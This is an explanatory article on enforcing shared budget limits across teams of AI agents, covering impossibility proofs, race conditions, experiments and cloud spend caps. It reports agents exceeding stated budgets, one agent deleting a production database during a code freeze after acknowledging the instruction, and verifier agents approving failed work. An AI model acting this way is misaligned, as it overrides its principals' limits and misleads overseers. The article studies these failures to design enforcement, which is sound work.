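# Enforcing aggregate limits when no single AI agent sees the whole budget

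## Shared limits and agents that each see only part of the spending

An aggregate constraint limits the combined effect of many actions. For example, a department may spend at most $50,000 a year, a trading desk may have at most $10 million at risk, or a program may send at most 100 requests a minute. Several payments, trades or requests can exceed such a limit together even if none exceeds it alone. Banks, databases and computer networks have enforced such limits for decades. Enforcing them is now a practical problem for AI too, because users give tasks to groups of agents that spend money and call paid services at the same time, while each agent sees only its own part of the work.

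### Agents, orchestrators and gateways

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on a user's behalf. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions". The model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests written by the model, for example to order a certain printer at $190. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then decides on the next step.

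An agent can use a tool call to start another agent. Willison (2025), a programmer, took apart Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found that it passed some research tasks to a "sub-agent" in this way. The agent that divides the task is the orchestrator, and each agent that receives a part is a sub-agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. In its example of a code review, the orchestrator sends one sub-agent to look for security holes, another to check the tests and another to check the style, and then combines their reports. Each sub-agent works in its own context window, which is the text available to the model, and returns a condensed result, so the orchestrator's context stays free for the main task. However, a sub-agent has no information about what the others have done unless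 the orchestrator provides it.

Dividing work among agents works well when the parts are independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers. A shared budget makes the parts dependent, because money one agent spends is no longer available to the others. The same problem arises when the agents belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday settings in which several users' agents shared a resource, such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than when one agent served all the users.

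A gateway is software that every protected action must pass through and that can refuse the action. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a large working example in which one lead agent split the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among 999 helpers, each in its own isolated virtual machine. Each machine's only outside connection was to a gateway, which called the language model and relayed requests to a shared database and code repository. This gateway handles the requests of all 1,000 agents, so it is a natural place to enforce a limit on their total, provided that agents cannot bypass it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explicitly assume that agents have no such bypass, so their proofs don't cover an agent that also has the company's credit card number.

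Suppose a user gives three purchasing agents, A, B and C, a joint budget of $500 to equip a small office. The orchestrator assigns the chairs to A, the monitor to B and the printer to C. A finds chairs for $200, B a monitor for $180 and C a printer for $190. Each agent compares its own price with $500 and correctly finds that it is lower, but together they spend $570. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on how teams of agents go wrong when every member is right, describes a budget like this as a constraint that falls outside every agent's scope.

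### What the limit requires

The exact definition needs the idea of a trace, which is the ordered sequence of actions that a system has taken. Let the actions in the trace cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, none of them negative, and let the budget be B. A prefix of the trace consists of its first k actions. The constraint is:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ B, for every k from 1 to n.

The office's running totals are $200, $380 and $570, so the third purchase breaks the limit. Whichever purchase came last would have broken it, so inspecting any single purchase can't reveal the fault.

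The limit has to hold for every prefix of the sequence of actions, not just for the final total, because the agents can overspend partway through and still finish under budget. Suppose A spends $300, B spends $250, and A then returns a chair for $100. The net total is $450, but after B's purchase the agents had spent $550 of a $500 budget. If the user's account held only $500, B's payment would have bounced. Checking only the final total is also impractical, because software has to decide on each action before it can determine whether more will follow.

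Zhu and Wang add that the sum must include actions whose outcome is still uncertain, such as an order that the gateway has sent but the shop has not yet confirmed. Checking that the agents' shares add up to no more than the budget covers only the moment of the check, not what happens to those shares afterwards.

### Cumulative spending, exposure and rate

The definition above is for cumulative spending, which never falls. Other limits apply to quantities that can fall. Suppose A orders something for $300, B orders something for $150, and C then tries to order something for $100. These three orders have a different result under each kind of limit.

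Under a cumulative limit of $500, the total is already $450 when C's request arrives, so the gateway refuses it. C can still spend up to $50, but the gateway will refuse the same request tomorrow and next month unless the user raises the budget.

Exposure is the amount that could be lost on open positions and commitments. Suppose the user doesn't limit the agents' total orders over the project, but wants no more than $500 tied up in open orders at any time. The gateway again refuses C's $100 order, because exposure would reach $550. A then cancels its $300 order without a fee, which reduces exposure to $150. C's order can now go through, bringing exposure to $250. The three orders add up to $550, but exposure never exceeded $450.

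A rate limit requires that, at any time t, charges in the moving window of the last W minutes total at most B. Suppose the limit is $500 in any 60 minutes, and agent A buys at 9:00 and agent B at 9:30. At 9:45 the gateway refuses agent C because its purchase would bring the total to $550. By 10:05, A's purchase is more than an hour old and no longer counts. Only B's $150 remains in the window, so C can buy without anyone cancelling an earlier purchase.

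A budget can also limit several resources. Zhu and Wang represent it as a list of whole numbers, one for each kind of resource, with money counted in cents. An action fits the budget only if it stays within every limit, and a surplus of one resource cannot offset a shortage of another without an explicit conversion rule. For example, the user might allow $500 and 20 orders, at most one of them non-refundable. Once A has bought a non-refundable item for $40, the gateway must refuse B a non-refundable item for $15, although $460 remains.

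Existing designs vary in what they count. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, tracks tool calls, US dollars and tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for model use. It stops a run when any limited amount reaches zero, but it has no list of model prices, so the application has to enter the dollar charges itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings, including ones on irreversible effects, computing cost and the number of times an agent may delegate onward. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an internal budget, which covers the agent's own computation, from an external budget, which covers what its actions cost. This distinction matters for the evidence below. A, B and C have an external budget of $500, and the computation they use to think about chairs is billed as well.

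### Preventing a breach, detecting it and compensating for it

In the cumulative limit example, the agents have spent $450 and C is about to spend $100. To prevent the breach, the gateway must refuse the order before it takes effect, which keeps the total at $450. If the system only detects breaches, the order goes through, and a monitor then adds up the charges, finds $550 and halts the agents. The overshoot, the amount by which the true total exceeds the limit, is then $50. Compensation means trying to undo the damage afterwards. If C returns the item and the shop keeps a $15 fee, the user has spent $465 in total.

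That last figure is below $500, but by the definition above the breach still happened. Zhu and Wang point out that a compensating refund can fail, cost money or repair only part of the harm, so they record it as a further action with its own authority and charge. A payment to a stranger, a published message or a disclosed secret may be impossible to undo.

Detection has a similar weakness. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that operating systems traditionally kill a process once it exceeds a limit, but that an agent may by then have run up large costs or taken irreversible actions. Detection is still useful as a second safeguard, for instance when a price turns out higher than the gateway had reason to expect.

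Telling agents about the limit does not ensure that they obey it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, after acknowledging an instruction to leave production alone. Nothing between the instruction and the database enforced the freeze. *Bounded Loops* also reports an enforcement defect in its own software that occurred even though everything an operator could inspect looked correct.

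Users also can't count on agents to restrain themselves. Lin and colleagues had five leading models of early 2026 estimate, at each step of a task, how much more budget they would need, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Task performance correlated only weakly with budget awareness (r ≈ 0.35), which gives little reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

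### How well documented the overruns are

Stories of runaway spending are easy to find. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, mention a student who accidentally used up a course's token budget. *Bounded Loops* mentions an engineering organisation that exhausted its annual AI budget in four months. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026 in 21 software projects.

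Khan started with agent projects that at least 1,000 users had starred on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code and report faults, and kept those that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report with a cost overrun in its title. Khan then searched the projects' reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and found 167 candidates. Of these, 110 contained a stated loss, a specific mechanism or an acknowledgement by the project's maintainers. The 63 confirmed incidents are reports by users whose costs had overrun. The other 47 are 28 admissions by maintainers that a limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for a limit, and 5 borderline cases. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days.

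A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, classified the cases as a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's acknowledgement or a feature request. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is (0.894 − 0.353) / (1 − 0.353), or about 0.84, which is high. But the raters' labels do not correspond exactly to the split of 63, 28, 14 and 5, which Khan describes as an editorial grouping, so the agreement is good evidence that the reports are what they appear to be but weaker evidence for the exact count of 63.

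The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently developed projects, but not how often they occur. Khan selected projects partly because they had the problem and has no count of the agent runs that stayed within budget. The catalogue also leaves out private incidents and closed platforms. As a partial check, Khan took 20 projects by popularity alone and found candidate cases in 12 of them, though only one person coded that sample. The rows per year rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents also rose, and Khan does not read the increase as a trend. No overrun in the catalogue was stopped before some user had paid for it, but this finding also needs caution because people seldom file fault reports when they have not lost money.

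Khan sorts all 110 rows into eight causal mechanisms. The largest group, with 27 rows, is retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays each time. Another 22 rows concern costs that the operator could not properly see, and 11 rows, from six projects, concern delegation to several agents at once. These counts are much less reliable than the case labels, because kappa was only 0.44 when the second rater assigned mechanisms. Retry loops and delegation faults were among the mechanisms that were hard to tell apart.

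Retry loops are relevant even with a single agent, since each attempt may cost only a few cents and only the total does harm. The delegation rows are the closest to the case of A, B and C. They typically describe a race condition in which several sub-agents check the same balance before any of them has recorded its spending. There are few of these rows, and like the rest of the catalogue, they concern the cost of running the agents, which Lin and colleagues call an internal budget, rather than what the agents bought.

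## Why separate checks cannot protect a shared total

When A, B and C overspent their $500 budget, none of them checked a shared record of their spending. Without such a record, the agents can guarantee they stay within the limit only by accepting that some of the money may go unused. Database researchers proved a general form of this result in 2014, and recent work on AI agents has restated and tested it.

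### A budget of 10 and two spends of 6

*Global Coherence* reduces the problem to two agents. A and B share a budget of 10, neither has spent anything yet, and each wants to buy something for 6. The argument has four steps:

1. A decides from its own view. It knows the budget, the price and its own spending so far, which is 0. Whatever rule A follows, the answer can depend only on this information.
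2. Several true totals are compatible with that view. B may have spent nothing, or it may have just spent 6. A's information is the same in both cases.
3. A's purchase is valid under one of these totals but not under the other. If B has spent nothing, the purchase brings the total to 6. If B has spent 6, it brings the total to 12.
4. A's rule gives the same answer in both cases. If the answer is to buy, A breaks the limit whenever B has already bought. If the answer is to refuse, A turns down an affordable purchase whenever B has not.

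So no rule based on A's view alone can both use the whole budget and always respect it.

More cautious rules can keep the total within the limit, but they cannot also let each agent use the whole budget when the other needs nothing. Suppose A may spend at most a and B at most b, regardless of what the other spends. Both agents may reach their maximum, so the limit is safe only if a + b ≤ 10. Letting each agent use the whole budget when the other needs nothing would require a = b = 10, which allows a total of 20. With a = b = 5, the limit is safe, but neither agent can buy its item for 6, even if the other buys nothing. Quotas have this inflexibility, while a common ledger avoids it by making each decision depend on what everyone has spent.

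*Global Coherence* states the general result that, for any budget of at least 1 and any group of at least two agents, two of them can each make a spend that is valid from the same starting state, even though the two spends together exceed the budget. This proves only that a breach is possible. If A, B and C each needed only a $50 item, their total would stay within the budget even with separate checks.

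### Invariant confluence

Large databases often keep copies of the same records on several servers. Each server can accept changes without waiting for the others, and the servers combine their changes later. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) works out when this is safe.

An invariant is a condition that every state of the database must satisfy, such as "the total is at most 10". A transaction is a group of operations that the database carries out together, such as recording a purchase. A set of transactions is invariant confluent with respect to an invariant if merging two valid states always gives another valid state, provided that the database can reach both from a common starting state through valid steps. In symbols, if I(D) means that state D satisfies the invariant and ⊔ is the merge operation, then for all such states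 D₁ and D₂:

I(D₁) and I(D₂) together imply I(D₁ ⊔ D₂).

The limit on total spending fails this test when spending is unrestricted. If the total starts at 0 and one server records A's purchase for 6 while another records B's, also for 6, both states are valid because each total is within the limit of 10. The merged state must include both purchases, so its total is 12, which is over the limit. Bailis and colleagues prove this with a counter that must stay below 2 and two servers that each add 1.

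Merging two valid logs cannot break a rule against deleting a particular record. Suppose the user requires the purchase log to keep the receipt for the chairs. If both logs contain the receipt, the merged log will too, so each server can enforce the rule alone. The same is true of a rule such as "no single order above $300", because a merged log contains an oversized order only if one of the original logs did. Agents working separately can therefore enforce a limit on each purchase, but not a limit on the sum.

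Whether separate checks can protect a shared total depends on the operations as well as the rule. Two purchases can together break an upper limit, but two refunds can't, because they only lower the total. If the database stops each of two servers from adding more than 5, merging any two valid states gives a total of at most 10, so separate checks can enforce a limit of 10.

Bailis and colleagues then prove that invariant confluence is necessary and sufficient for a system to work without coordination. Working without coordination means that every server's records always stay valid, the servers' records eventually agree, no transaction waits for another, and a server refuses a transaction only if it would break the invariant in that server's own copy. The limit of 10 rules this out because the server handling A's purchase can't tell whether B is also buying. It has to approve the purchase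 if B isn't buying, so it also approves it if B is. B's server does the same, and the merged total is 12. The designer therefore has to let servers refuse some purchases that would fit within the limit or make them communicate before they approve. Never merging the records would hide the overspending without preventing it.

Bailis and colleagues calculate that confirming each transaction between Virginia and Oregon takes about 83 milliseconds, which allows only about 12 conflicting transactions a second. That limit is serious for a busy database but would hardly matter to three agents that place a few orders an hour, so speed is a weak reason for them to skip a common check.

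### The observation-aliasing theorem

*Global Coherence* extends the argument from databases to any decision-maker with a partial view. Let x be the true state of the world, Ω(x) what the decision-maker observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it. Aliasing means that different states produce the same observation. According to the observation-aliasing theorem, a fixed rule that always chooses a valid action exists if and only if, for every possible observation y, all the states that produce y have at least one valid action in common:

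⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x with Ω(x) = y.

A rule that sees only y must choose the same action in every state that produces y. If the rule is always valid, that action belongs to the set of valid actions for each of those states. Conversely, if these sets share an action for every y, the rule can choose that action.

The impossibility theorem applies to a budget only if the user also requires the agent to buy whenever the purchase fits, because an agent that never buys anything never breaks the limit. With that requirement, A must buy if B has spent nothing and refuse if B has spent 6, but A cannot tell the two cases apart. The best A can guarantee is to be right half the time in each case, by tossing a coin. With k indistinguishable states that all need different actions, the best guarantee is a 1/k chance of acting correctly.

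*Global Coherence* includes a related proposition about software that approves or refuses requests using only a summary of the state. The software can judge every request correctly only if any two states with the same summary allow the same actions. Suppose a team may run 20 commands and the software records only whether any are left. It can't distinguish 10 remaining commands from 1, so it can safely approve only one at a time. Recording the number left solves the problem, and the software doesn't need to record who ran the earlier commands or why.

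The theorem also implies that agents that only talk among themselves can't learn anything that their combined observations didn't already contain. Each message depends only on the sender's observations and on earlier messages. If the user's bank has deducted a fee that no agent has seen, A, B and C can't discover it by discussing the budget.

### Stronger models and more messages

Making a model more capable may not help it work out what other agents have done. *Global Coherence* tested the general idea with 40 puzzles and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol. Each puzzle contained a log of 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting, and the model had to name the version now in force. With the whole log visible, it solved all 40. The experiment then hid the last entry, which left three possible answers, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The model solved 12, 17 and 14 puzzles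 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A planner and a verifier working together solved 13, and a majority vote over five attempts solved 13 of 39. None of these scores is significantly better than guessing. When given one sentence naming the current version, the model again solved all 40.

The low scores follow from the design of the puzzles, so they illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The model's drop in confidence, from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the entry was hidden, is more informative. A capable model can apparently notice that it lacks information, so it could stop and ask even though it can't deduce the missing fact.

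Capable agents can also overspend when they have all the information they need. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave single agents a fixed budget for paid tools and told them the cost after every call. Strong models still often exceeded the budget because they repeated failed calls and explored unproductively. More advanced reasoning models stayed within budget more often, but only by being so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to these agents, since they knew what they had spent. Their overspending is a separate problem, and a team of agents can have both.

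More messages could help with the office budget, because each agent knows its own spending, so the three together know the total. *Global Coherence* classes this kind of failure as a fault in the team's protocol, not an impossibility. A could ask B and C what they have spent, and B and C could promise to buy nothing until A has finished. But the agents would then be coordinating through messages instead of checking separately, and this would protect the budget only as long as every agent reported correctly and kept its promise. If B and C kept buying after they replied, A would act on an out-of-date total.

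### A manager agent

The user could instead ask the orchestrator to watch the budget. If the orchestrator receives only summaries from its sub-agents, it too has only a partial view, and the theorem still applies. If it holds the current total and must approve every purchase, this can work. But it is then acting as a gateway, and a language model is less dependable in that role than ordinary software that adds up prices.

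*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well one agent supervises another. The benchmark divides each task among three roles. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't change files. The Executor edits files and runs commands but receives only a brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then passes or fails the work. Each role runs in a separate container, so the operating system enforces these permissions.

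Verifiers approved 49% of the work that an automatic grader had failed, counting only cases where they gave a verdict, or 22% if missing verdicts count as rejections. Information also got lost between the roles. The Planner's messages contained 79% of the terms that were critical to the requirements, but the Executor's commands and their results contained only 24%. The Executor may have followed some requirements without repeating their wording, so the 24% may understate how much information reached it. Checking code is harder than adding up a budget, so these error rates may not carry over, but they show that appointing a supervisor doesn't ensure that it catches violations.

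### The TeamBench experiment

The remaining suggestion is to show every agent the running total. *Global Coherence* tested this on a TeamBench task that allowed the whole team 20 command runs. GPT-6 Sol played all three roles, and each condition had five trials. An ordinary team worked without a live count. A second team saw the count but could continue past 20. For a third team, the software kept the count and blocked the 21st command run.

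| Condition | Teams that exceeded 20 | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72, median 70 |
| Live count shown | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| 21st run refused | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 each time |

The live count cut the median overshoot from 50 runs to 9, but four of the five teams still broke the limit, even though each already included a Planner and a Verifier. In a follow-up with the same task and random seeds, a live count again left four of five teams over the limit. Fixed allowances of 14 runs for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier prevented every breach.

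Five runs per condition are enough to detect a very large difference. Of the 10 runs with ordinary teams or teams with enforcement, 5 exceeded the limit, and all 5 were from ordinary teams. If enforcement made no difference, the probability of that split would be 1/252, or 0.004, because there are 252 ways to choose 5 runs from 10. The corresponding probability for the live count against enforcement is 5/210, or 0.024.

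The experiment can't show whether a live count prevents any breaches. Nine of the ten runs without enforcement exceeded the limit, and the one exception would have had an even chance of falling in the live-count group even if the count had no effect. The failure rate with a live count is also uncertain, since four failures in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%. That range applies only to one model and one task, and other teams might respond differently to a live count.

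The zero in the last row doesn't depend on statistics in the same way. Software that refuses the 21st run will always refuse it, provided it counts correctly and agents can't bypass it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the limit failed because the guard counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the team's actual shell commands. An audit later found that teams had issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20.

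Enforcement did not appear to reduce the quality of the work. On the budgeted task, teams with enforcement earned an average of 0.874 of the available credit, and ordinary teams earned 0.860. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for overspending, because the enforced condition also added a stricter check before the Verifier could approve the work.

### Why a visible total differs from an enforced one

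An agent that can see the total may still exceed the limit, because it weighs the total against other considerations, such as an unfinished task or a test that one more command might fix. If the gateway checks the total before an action takes effect, the limit holds whatever the agent decides.

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the two effects in a much larger experiment. They ran single coding agents on program repairs, 544 times in each of the main conditions. Agents with no stated budget used an average of 10,088 tokens. When the researchers told agents they had 1,532 tokens but did not enforce the limit, average use fell by only 8%, to 9,281, about six times the stated budget. When the software enforced the limit, agents used about 600 tokens on average, whether or not they knew of it.

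The share of successful repairs fell from 73.5% to 53.5% when the software enforced the limit without telling the agents. Telling the agents about the enforced limit raised the share to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length raised it to 60.7%, so knowing the budget did not help the agents use it better. A countdown after each turn did not help either. Nabi and colleagues used small open models on short tasks, and an agent can't easily count its own tokens, so stronger agents with a budget in dollars might benefit more from knowing their limit.

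Even if every agent obeys the limit and can see the current total, together they can still exceed it. If the display shows one run left, the Executor and the Verifier can both read it and each start a command before the count changes.

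## Race conditions and out-of-date balances

A shared ledger lets every agent check the same total, but agents can still overspend if they read it too early or if charges reach it too late. Ordinary software has the same problem, but the gap between reading a balance and acting on it is often longer with AI agents, because the model may take a second or two to decide what to do next.

### Two purchases from the same $100

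Suppose A, B and C have spent $400 of their $500, and A and B each want an item for $80. Each agent reads the ledger, approves its own purchase if the price fits, pays, and then writes the new balance. The steps can interleave as follows:

| Step | What happens | Ledger shows | Really left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the ledger | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | B reads the ledger | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | A approves its purchase and pays $80 | $100 | $20 |
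| 4 | B approves its purchase and pays $80 | $100 | −$60 |
| 5 | A writes 100 − 80 | $20 | −$60 |
| 6 | B writes 100 − 80 | $20 | −$60 |

The agents have now spent $560, $60 over the limit, but the ledger shows $20 left. B's entry has overwritten A's, an error programmers call a lost update. C could still buy something for $20 and bring the total to $580.

The lost update would be avoided if each agent subtracted $80 from the ledger's current balance instead of writing a balance it had calculated earlier. The ledger would then correctly show −$60. But both agents would already have paid, so this change would only make the overshoot visible, not prevent it.

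If A had finished step 5 before B read the ledger, B would have found $20 and refused. This is a race condition because the result depends on timing, and it can stay hidden through many tests. Suppose each agent takes two seconds between reading and writing, and each buys once at a random moment in the same hour. The intervals overlap in only about one trial in 900. An orchestrator that starts all its sub-agents at once makes an overlap much more likely.

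### A race, a late charge and a changed price

Two other faults also let an agent approve a purchase that doesn't fit, and they need different remedies.

A race occurs when one agent checks the balance and another agent acts before the first can update it. Making the check and the update one indivisible step prevents this, and reservation relies on this.

A balance is stale when the ledger leaves out spending that has already happened or begun. Suppose A buys its item at 9:00 but the shop doesn't report the charge until 9:30. At 9:10 B reads a balance of $100 and approves its own $80 purchase. Making B's check and update indivisible wouldn't help, because A's charge isn't in the ledger yet. This can happen with only one agent, since A could buy again at 9:10. The remedy is to record each amount when the gateway approves it, without waiting for the bill.

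Conditions outside the ledger can also change after an agent checks the balance. Suppose only A is buying and the ledger correctly shows $100 left. The item costs $80 when A checks, but the shop raises the price to $120 before A pays, so the agents exceed their budget by $20. Locking the ledger would not have stopped the shop from raising the price. A needs to send an order that states a maximum price and fails if the price is higher.

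### How large the overshoot can be

Suppose n agents share a limit, each has at most one unrecorded call at a time, and no call costs more than m. Let R be the recorded total when the gateway checks a new call, and let U be the total cost of the calls it has approved but not yet recorded. If the new call costs c and the gateway approves it, the true total becomes R + U + c.

A careful gateway approves the call only if R + c is within the limit, so the overshoot is at most U. The other n − 1 agents have at most one unrecorded call each, which gives:

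overshoot ≤ (n − 1) × m.

Many systems use a looser check that approves any call while R is below the limit. The new call can then also cross the limit, so the overshoot can approach n × m.

With A and B and a maximum price of $80, the careful check allows an overshoot of up to $80. In the example it was $60, because the first purchase left $20 unspent. If C joins, the maximum overshoot is $160 with the careful check and $240 with the looser one. A team of 1,000 agents, the size of the one that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, could overshoot by almost $500 even if no call cost more than 50 cents.

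The looser check can fail badly with a single agent if one step costs much more than the limit. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) reported two tests in which a one-cent ceiling stopped the run only after usage had reached about $0.48 and $0.40, as estimated under a subscription rather than invoiced. The test protocol described the ceiling as a reservation, but the records showed that it acted only after spending crossed the limit. Lowering such a ceiling doesn't reduce the cost of the next call.

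The bound also holds only if every charge eventually enters the ledger, which lost updates prevent. Suppose A and B share a $500 balance and repeatedly buy $50 items at the same time, with one agent's ledger entry overwriting the other's. Each round costs $100 but lowers the recorded balance by only $50. After ten rounds, the recorded balance is zero, but the agents have spent $1,000.

When agents keep making new calls before the old charges appear, time gives a better measure than the number of agents. Suppose joint spending runs at a steady rate r and every charge reaches the ledger after a delay d. The recorded total reaches the limit d later than the true total does, and in the meantime the agents spend about:

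overshoot ≈ r × d.

If A, B and C together spend $2 a minute and charges appear after 10 minutes, the overshoot is about $20. If charges take a day to appear, it is $2,880, almost six times the whole budget. If r counts only finished calls, calls still under way when the gateway stops the agents can add as much as n × m to the overshoot.

The user can allow for a short lag by stopping the agents early. With a 10-minute lag, a threshold of $480 would keep this team within $500. With a one-day lag, no threshold would work, because the necessary margin is larger than the budget. The calculation also depends on knowing the agents' maximum spending rate, and a faulty agent may spend far faster than usual.

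### Testing the race

Khan tested a deliberately faulty program that gave several agents work at once and let other agents act between one agent's budget check and its update. It exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Khan also tested three corrected versions, including one that used a Python counter protected by a lock, and none exceeded the budget in its 30 runs.

Only one agent at a time can hold a lock. If A takes it before reading the ledger and releases it after writing the new balance, B has to wait and then reads a balance of $20. The faulty program used Python's asyncio library, which switches between tasks whenever one is waiting, for instance for a model's reply. It normally runs only one task at a time, but the race can still happen if a task checks the balance before the wait and updates it afterwards.

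Statistically, zero failures in 30 runs could still mean a failure rate of up to about 10%. The better reason to trust the lock is that it prevents the harmful order of steps, provided every agent uses it. The 30 failures show that this pattern reliably overspends, but not how often programmers write it. The 11 delegation cases in Khan's catalogue are better evidence that programmers do write it.

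Khan also built a budget library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses a value after handing it to another part of the program. A programmer who tries to spend the same budget again after delegating it gets an error before the program can run. With a single agent, neither the library nor a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates exceeded the limit in 30 runs. The library's advantage is that a programmer working with several agents can't forget the safeguard.

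### Agents that act on a changed world

A lock on the ledger doesn't protect an agent from changes elsewhere. A program may check a condition and then act as though it still holds, a fault security researchers call "time-of-check to time-of-use" (TOCTOU). *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this fault in agents that read something with one tool call and act on it with a later one.

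The researchers built a set of tasks, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, an existing test environment that simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. They kept the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and did not test prompt injection, an attack through malicious text. After reading the correct sequence of calls for each task, they judged 56 of the 66 potentially vulnerable. In these, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that nobody has changed it.

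Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with OpenAI's model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the agent's plans.
- Fusing two calls into one tool, so that the model didn't stop to think between them, cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

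With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The first drop is only about three of the 66 tasks and could easily be chance. The shorter gap is a much clearer result, but how much it helps depends on how often the relevant record changes. If another agent changes the record about once a minute at random times, the chance of a change during the gap falls from about 3% to 0.1%. If a large team changes it ten times a second, the chance during a gap of 0.08 seconds is still about 55%.

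There is still little research on this fault in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers on what happens when an agent's decisions reach a computer and classed only two as work on the gap between check and use.

### Alerts, soft caps and hard caps

Users often rely on the company that bills them to limit the cost of running agents, as opposed to what the agents buy. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, distinguishes a soft cap, which sends a warning email when spending reaches the limit, from a hard cap, which cuts off the service and returns errors. A soft cap only alerts the user, so spending can continue while the user is asleep. Willison argues that services should have hard caps by default and let customers opt out.

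Providers introduced several hard caps in the summer of 2026. Google Cloud launched its spend caps in July, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced spend limits in September. Torii, a software company, counted five new spending controls from major providers between 18 June and 26 August, including OpenAI's return to hard limits for projects and organisations. Most of the documented caps act on a record of past usage, so even hard caps take effect after a delay.

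Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a guide for customers, describes this delay. The system estimates costs from list prices because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports. It sends alerts when the estimate passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, and above 100% it blocks new requests for the rest of the month. Google warns that enforcement is not instantaneous. Requests already under way run to completion and the customer pays for any excess, so the guide recommends setting the cap slightly below the true limit.

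PPC Land reports a delay of about 10 minutes for the Gemini API, through which programs call Google's language models. It also mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after the developer had deleted all the access keys. At that rate, a 10-minute delay costs $100. Vercel, which hosts web applications, checks spending every few minutes and says it may pause a project several minutes after the project has used up its budget. Like Google, it suggests setting the budget below the most the customer is willing to spend.

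A cap may also cover less than the customer's whole budget. Google's cap covers one service in one project, so an agent team that uses two services needs two caps, and two $500 caps allow $1,000 of spending. Storage and other continuously running resources keep adding charges after the cap takes effect. If the customer lifts the cap by hand, it won't take effect again that month unless the customer also raises the amount.

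AWS applies its limit to a whole project, and so far offers it only to some customers. It sends alerts at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, or when the project is on course to reach it within 10 days. At the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources. Optional controls can act sooner. About seven days before the project is expected to reach the limit, they block new resources. They pause idle resources at about five days and stop the most expensive resources at about four. These controls suit costs that rise over days, but they have little time to act against an agent that uses up a month's budget in an hour.

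The delay in AWS's older budget tools can be much longer than a few minutes. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that AWS logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data about a day later. Automatic budget actions wait for that data to refresh, so someone with a stolen key could spend for hours, which could explain a $14,000 bill in the case under discussion. InfoQ recommends alerts on the calls themselves, which don't prevent the first call but shorten d from about a day to minutes.

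Prepaying can also create a hard limit, since the provider can stop service when the balance reaches zero, but only if the balance isn't refilled automatically. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive whose AI usage wallet charged his card another $1,000 every time it ran out, which he didn't notice until he saw the total.

### A $50,000 bill in under an hour

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a recent example of a high spending rate. According to Churchill's account in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a financial company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls,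 ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

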